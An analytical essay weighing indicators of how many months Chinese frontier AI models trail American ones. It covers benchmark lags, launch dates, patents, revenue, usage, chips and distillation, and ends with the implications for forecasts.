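Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The estimate that it lagged by one to two months was correct on that index in July, but it described the week of the launch rather than China's usual position. The measured lag is smallest on the day a follower releases a model and largest on the day a leader does.

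Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it scored 46 to 47 points on the same index, 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models. This implies that the leaders had about 58 points and that the gap was around 20%, only weeks after Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3%. On a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American model that EconoTimes does not name. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5 on that index, so large American companies outside the leading group can also lag by several months.

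Opinions about the general lag differ as much as the scores. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the lag was two or three years until DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since shrunk to two or three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on a stronger one's outputs. Ahmed's figure is a forecast that can't be checked against test scores until Chinese developers release their next models.

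## Which industrial indicators work for frontier AI

Test scores can place a Chinese model within a few months of an American one, but they can't show who invented its methods, who uses it, or how well it would do without American chips and data. Economists built several of the older indicators to answer questions like these, so this section checks which ones still work for AI.

An indicator has to meet three conditions. AI companies must produce the data it needs. It must show changes within months, because most estimates of China's lag are under a year, and a statistic published every two years could miss a change of leader. It must also track the best models, since a country can sell many mediocre models.

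| Indicator | Do the data exist for AI? | Does it move within months? | Does it track the frontier? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch dates | Yes | Yes | Yes, if tests show that the products match | Use |
| First use of a method | Only for published methods | Yes | Partly | Use with care |
| Revenue | Partly | Yes | Weakly | Use for commercial position |
| Usage | Partly | Yes | No | Don't use for leadership |
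| Downloads | Only for open-weight models | Yes | No | Don't use for leadership |
| Patents | Yes | No | No | Use for who learns from whom |
| Export complexity | No | No | No | Drop |
| Domestic content | Roughly | Yes | Not by itself | Use to correct other measures |
| Expert estimates | Yes | No | Partly | Use as a cross-check |

Official output statistics fail all three tests. The latest figures in the Hamilton Index are for 2022, and they count AI as part of IT services.

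### The o1 and R1 pair

Launch dates are the industrial indicator that works best for frontier AI, because companies release models on a known day and outsiders can usually test them within weeks. But comparing launch dates requires steps that several firms reach at different times, and AI has few of them. Model names such as GPT-5 and Kimi K3 can't serve as steps because they are brands and, like the names of chip processes, don't measure anything.

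The clearest step in recent years was the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI launched the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025. Both companies released their reasoning models in two stages, so even this pair gives three lags:

| OpenAI's launch | DeepSeek's launch | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
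| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 1.5 |

The middle row compares o1-preview with R1, a finished product. Customers could pay to use o1-preview from the start, so this does not repeat the mistake of comparing TSMC's trial production with SMIC's volume production. On the Epoch index, R1 scored above o1-mini, which OpenAI launched on the same day as o1-preview, and below the full o1. Four months is therefore the best estimate of how long DeepSeek took to match what OpenAI was selling in September. The 1.5 months in the last row is too short, because R1 had not quite matched o1.

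Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several developers, including DeepSeek, had reasoning models within months of o1, some of them using much less computation. It estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training computation, though the figure for o1 is a guess. One explanation is that o1 showed rivals that the approach worked, so they could pursue it without fear of wasting their effort.

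R1's four-month lag was probably shorter than is usual for China. SCSP, an American think tank, reads approximate values off Epoch's chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The gap between the two countries' best models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then rose to nine by that November. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks, also finds that the gap was smallest around the launch of R1. GPT-4 is probably unusual in the other direction, since Chinese developers needed at least 14 months to match it.

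Launch dates also can't measure a lag without a test of whether the two products match. Kimi K3 came out seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 49 days after Opus 4.8, as scaling01 points out. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, it beat Opus 4.8 on most tests, which would make the lag at most seven weeks, but the Epoch index puts the lag at four to five months.

The choice of launch date matters less. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, according to the dates in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Those 11 days would add little to a five-month lag but almost a third to the shortest estimate, 1.2 months.

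### Methods that Chinese labs introduced first

Epoch AI names two innovations from DeepSeek, which published both in the first half of 2024, before o1-preview.

The first, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Earlier versions often needed a second large model to judge how good each attempt was. GRPO does without it by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the answers:

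advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right one.

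The other method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a language model needs to generate text. The model uses a stored record of all the text so far to produce each new word, and MLA compresses that record.

Both methods save computing power, as one would expect from a company short of chips. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with the larger steps, including modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computation. On this evidence, Chinese labs have led in some kinds of efficiency but have not yet opened a new direction that American labs had to follow.

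A list of firsts can include only what companies publish. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users and did not explain how it trained the model. DeepSeek published its method for R1, including a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek was first to publish that result, but OpenAI may have found it earlier. Such a list therefore favours China, because its leading labs publish more.

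American use of Chinese models might be better evidence, since Volkswagen's use of XPeng's technology was a good sign of parity in electric cars. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But Volkswagen could have used its own designs, while an American developer who wants a strong model to download and modify has few American options, because the leading American companies don't release their weights. Using a Chinese model may only show that it is the best one available for free.

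### Revenue, usage and downloads

Market share gives completely different answers depending on whether it counts money, use or copies.

Chinese developers are far behind in revenue. NDTV reported that one Chinese start-up, apparently Moonshot, had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, up from $200 million in April. OpenAI's chief executive said in late 2025 that his company would finish that year above $20 billion. The start-up was therefore earning less than 2% of that.

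Chinese models can look like the leaders when measured by usage. Four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies' models, so it attracts people who compare prices. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Anthropic's Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter.

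Chinese developers lead in downloads. Egypt Independent reported that Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most-downloaded open model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. But download counts exclude the strongest American models, because nobody can download Claude or the models behind ChatGPT's paid service. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a downloaded copy may serve a million people or never run.

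The three measures diverge because the two countries' companies sell in different ways. DW reports that American companies keep their models closed and charge for access, while many Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. For example, suppose customers have 100 tasks. Both countries' models can do 90, and only the American model can do the other ten. The American model costs $1 per task and the Chinese one 10 cents.

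| | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done | 90 | 10 |
| Share of usage | 90% | 10% |
| Revenue | $9 | $10 |
| Share of revenue | 47% | 53% |
| Tasks only it can do | 0 | 10 |

If customers download the Chinese model and run it on their own computers, its developer's share of revenue falls to zero even though usage hasn't changed. The smaller the lag between open-weight and closed models, the more tasks both can do. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the closed ones on average since January 2026, so the cheaper model is good enough for a lot of everyday work.

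In solar panels, scale probably helped Chinese firms take the technical lead. Open weights weaken that link between scale and technical leadership. When a customer runs Kimi on its own servers, Moonshot receives neither a fee nor a record of what the customer asked. Moonshot may still gain from outside programmers who test and improve the model, as one expert told DW. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) consider it uncertain whether the various ways of earning money from open-weight models can last.

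Revenue is the best of the three indicators for judging leadership. Customers who pay more when a cheaper alternative exists presumably get something better, as with Korean gas carriers. But revenue also depends on sales staff, reputation and access to markets. Anthropic, for example, doesn't allow customers in China to use its models, so a fair comparison would leave out the Chinese market.

### AI patents and what they leave out

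Even counting AI patents is difficult, because neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for them. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise them. In tests, 97% of the patents it labelled as AI were AI patents, and it found 91% of all the AI patents. They estimate the same figures at about 41% and 38% for the American patent office's own dataset.

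China has granted more AI patents than the United States every year since 2020. In 2023 it granted 3.8 times as many (183,302 against 48,197), but it also granted 3.9 times as many patents overall. AI accounted for 20.5% of Chinese patents and 21.2% of American ones, so China's lead in AI patents is no larger than its lead in patents overall.

The citations are more informative. Fang and colleagues measured how much Chinese inventors rely on American patents, after allowing for the number of patents available to cite:

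reliance on American patents = (citations to American patents ÷ number of American patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

A value of 1 means that Chinese inventors cite an average American patent as often as an average Chinese one. If they make 300 citations to 6 million American patents and 400 citations to 4 million Chinese ones, the value is 50 per million divided by 100 per million, or 0.5. Dividing by the domestic citation rate also removes some of the difference in citation habits between patent offices, because doubling the citations to both countries' patents leaves the value unchanged.

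This reliance has grown in both directions since about 2005, but unevenly. Chinese AI patents rely on American patents more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents rely on Chinese patents less than other American patents do. The imbalance is largest in algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, concludes that Chinese inventors still depend on American knowledge much more than American inventors depend on Chinese knowledge.

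The real imbalance may be larger, because the count of American patents goes back to 1976 and the Chinese count only to 2010. Inventors seldom cite very old patents, so including them lowers the average number of citations per American patent. This understates Chinese reliance on American patents and overstates American reliance on Chinese patents.

None of this shows when China reached its position at the frontier. The data end with patents granted in 2023, before the first reasoning model, and many of those patents describe inventions that were already several years old. The main patent holders also aren't the companies that make leading language models. IBM is near the top in every American category, and State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, ranks high in several Chinese ones.

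Leading developers have little reason to patent their training methods. A patent would reveal the method to rivals, and the owner could hardly tell whether a rival was using it inside a private data centre. Secrecy therefore keeps many American advances out of the patent record. Open publication can keep Chinese advances out too, since a lab that has published a method may not bother to patent it. Nobody knows whether these omissions cancel out or skew patent counts in favour of one country.

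### How much of a Chinese model is Chinese

Export complexity has no counterpart in AI. Customs records don't capture a programmer in Brazil downloading Qwen or sending a question to Claude. Even if they did, the Economic Complexity Index could not distinguish between two countries that both export frontier models, because it is based on which products a country exports competitively.

Domestic value added has a counterpart in frontier AI. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer proposed dividing Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models to speed up research. Tilmanr and Schaeffer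 want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down for safety. A lag in months can't answer that, because a developer that depends on American models might slow down too.

The foreign and domestic parts of an AI model are much harder to separate than those of a phone, whose components all have prices. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text using 2,048 chips from the American company Nvidia. Judged by its chips, R1 was entirely foreign. If a developer added 100 billion tokens of American model output to that much text, the foreign share of its data would be under 1%, but those tokens could affect the model far more than that share suggests.

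A better definition is the capability that a model would lose without the foreign input. But the losses from removing each input separately don't sum to the loss from removing them all. Suppose a model would score 130 with neither American chips nor distillation, 140 with the chips alone, 136 with distillation alone and 150 with both. Removing distillation lowers the score by 10 points and removing the chips lowers it by 14, for a total of 24, but removing both lowers it by only 20. Each input adds more when the other is present, so any division of the 20 points between them is partly arbitrary.

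The loss can still be turned into time:

home-grown lag = measured lag + points lost without foreign inputs ÷ leader's yearly gain

If Kimi K3 would score 3.5 points lower without distillation, and the American frontier gains 14 points a year, then distillation shortens K3's lag by three months, from about eight months to the measured five. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how many points K3 would actually lose, and Moonshot may not know either.

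### The evidence on chips

The United States has far more computing power than China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

This has not produced a gap of the same size in capability. Epoch AI's estimates of training computation, with an earlier version of its scores, show how loosely the two are connected:

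| Model | Released | Training computation (trillion trillion operations) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (United States) | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (United States) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (United States) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computation. The computation estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that Kimi K2.5 used much less. Part of the difference comes from Kimi K2.5 being developed later, since methods improve every month for everyone. Part may come from distillation, which lets a developer benefit from computation that someone else paid for.

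RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025 and argued that the American advantage in chips would matter more. The prediction was wrong by the Epoch index, which put the best Chinese model about seven months behind that November. The argument about chips may still be right. Developers use more computing for experiments than for the final training run, and they also need chips to serve customers, so a shortage can hurt them in ways the table doesn't show.

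Asia Society argues the opposite, that the gap shrank to two or three months while the United States was tightening its export controls. Most estimates of the gap are longer, and controls take years to have their full effect because developers keep using the chips they already own.

### The evidence on distillation

Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe distillation (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen.

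Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of doing this to Claude on a large scale, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP lists the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to each:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and they cover different periods. Even if they are accurate, the numbers of exchanges don't match the ranking of the models. Moonshot made the best Chinese model on the Epoch index in January, April and July 2026 with a small fraction of Alibaba's exchanges, and DeepSeek had very few. The comparison is imperfect because the companies may also have used other American models, but it doesn't suggest that the heaviest user of Claude gets the best results.

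Experts disagree about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work replied that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve the later stages of training noticeably. According to the article, the benefit probably can't be expressed in months.

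In DeepSeek's experiments, distillation transferred more of R1's ability in mathematics than in science. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's output, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but 62% on a graduate-level science test, compared with R1's 72%. The smallest model scored 84% in mathematics and 34% in science. Distillation can therefore make a model look closer to the frontier than it is if the tests concentrate on skills that transfer easily. Epoch AI guesses that, across a wide range of skills, distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

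*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese progress would continue without distillation, because training on another model's answers mainly provides a starting point. The large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts. The reasoning-only version of R1 shows that a model can do without even that starting point, though this version was less efficient and somewhat erratic. The essay was written by an employee of Zyphra, which also trains on other models' output, but Interconnects makes the same point about reinforcement learning.

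For trains, an imported part counted against leadership only if Chinese makers could not replace it. By that rule, chips are a more serious dependence than distilled answers. SMIC is still at least six years behind at 5 nm, so a developer that lost access to Nvidia's chips would have to use worse ones. Chinese developers could replace distilled answers by paying experts to write solutions, as American companies do. That would be slower and much more expensive, but it would not require American permission.

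### What a steady lag means for forecasts

The catch-up times of older industries can't be applied directly to AI. Chinese researchers were building very large language models by 2021, so China has had about five years to catch up in AI. No industry in the earlier comparison reached parity in under 14 years, so the survival estimate would give China no chance of reaching parity in AI before 2035. That result comes from a sample of only 13 industries, none of which released a new product every few weeks.

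The older industries are more useful for interpreting the lag itself. The seven-month average that Epoch AI found is not enough to predict whether China will stay behind or soon take the lead, because Chinese firms with similar records have done both. BOE trailed by several years in successive sizes of display glass, then opened the first factory for the next size. SMIC had a similar record in chips but then stalled.

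A permanent follower keeps pace with the leader by copying each advance after seeing it. If it needs one month to study a new American model, two to work out the method and three to train its own version, it will always be six months behind. Better engineers could shorten the lag but never remove it, because there is nothing to copy until the leader launches. Drawing on conversations with people in the industry, aiproem describes this kind of following in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*. In that account, DeepSeek supplies a strong base model, and other Chinese labs close much of the remaining gap in the later stages of training.

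The other kind of follower would make the same advances by itself, but six months later because it has fewer chips. Its record looks the same as the copier's, and the difference would appear only if the leader stopped. If American companies paused for a year, the copier would catch up within six months and then have nothing left to follow. The independent developer would catch up after six months and keep advancing, so it would be six months ahead by the end of the year.

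Most real developers are somewhere in between, and the evidence on methods and distillation suggests that Chinese developers are too. They can clearly train strong models without copying every step, but they have rarely had to choose a direction without an American example.

The lag in months can also stay steady while the pace of progress changes. When the American frontier was rising by six points a year, a seven-month lag equalled 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, it equals about eight. To keep the lag the same, Chinese developers must have more than doubled their pace, yet the capability gap also more than doubled. If AI systems start to do much of the research, the country with more chips can run more of them. Parrack and Epoch AI both expect this to favour the United States, and the lag would then grow even if Chinese developers kept improving at their present rate.

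American companies' restricted models could help test how much Chinese labs rely on distillation, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks, as could Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected defenders. But GPT-5.5 Pro was public and about as capable overall, so Z.ai may have distilled that instead. The curbs on chips and distillation could provide a broader test of reliance on foreign inputs. If the lag behind American models grows to nine months, as Ahmed reports it might, those inputs were probably important. But it will be hard to tell which curb mattered, with both arriving at about the same time.
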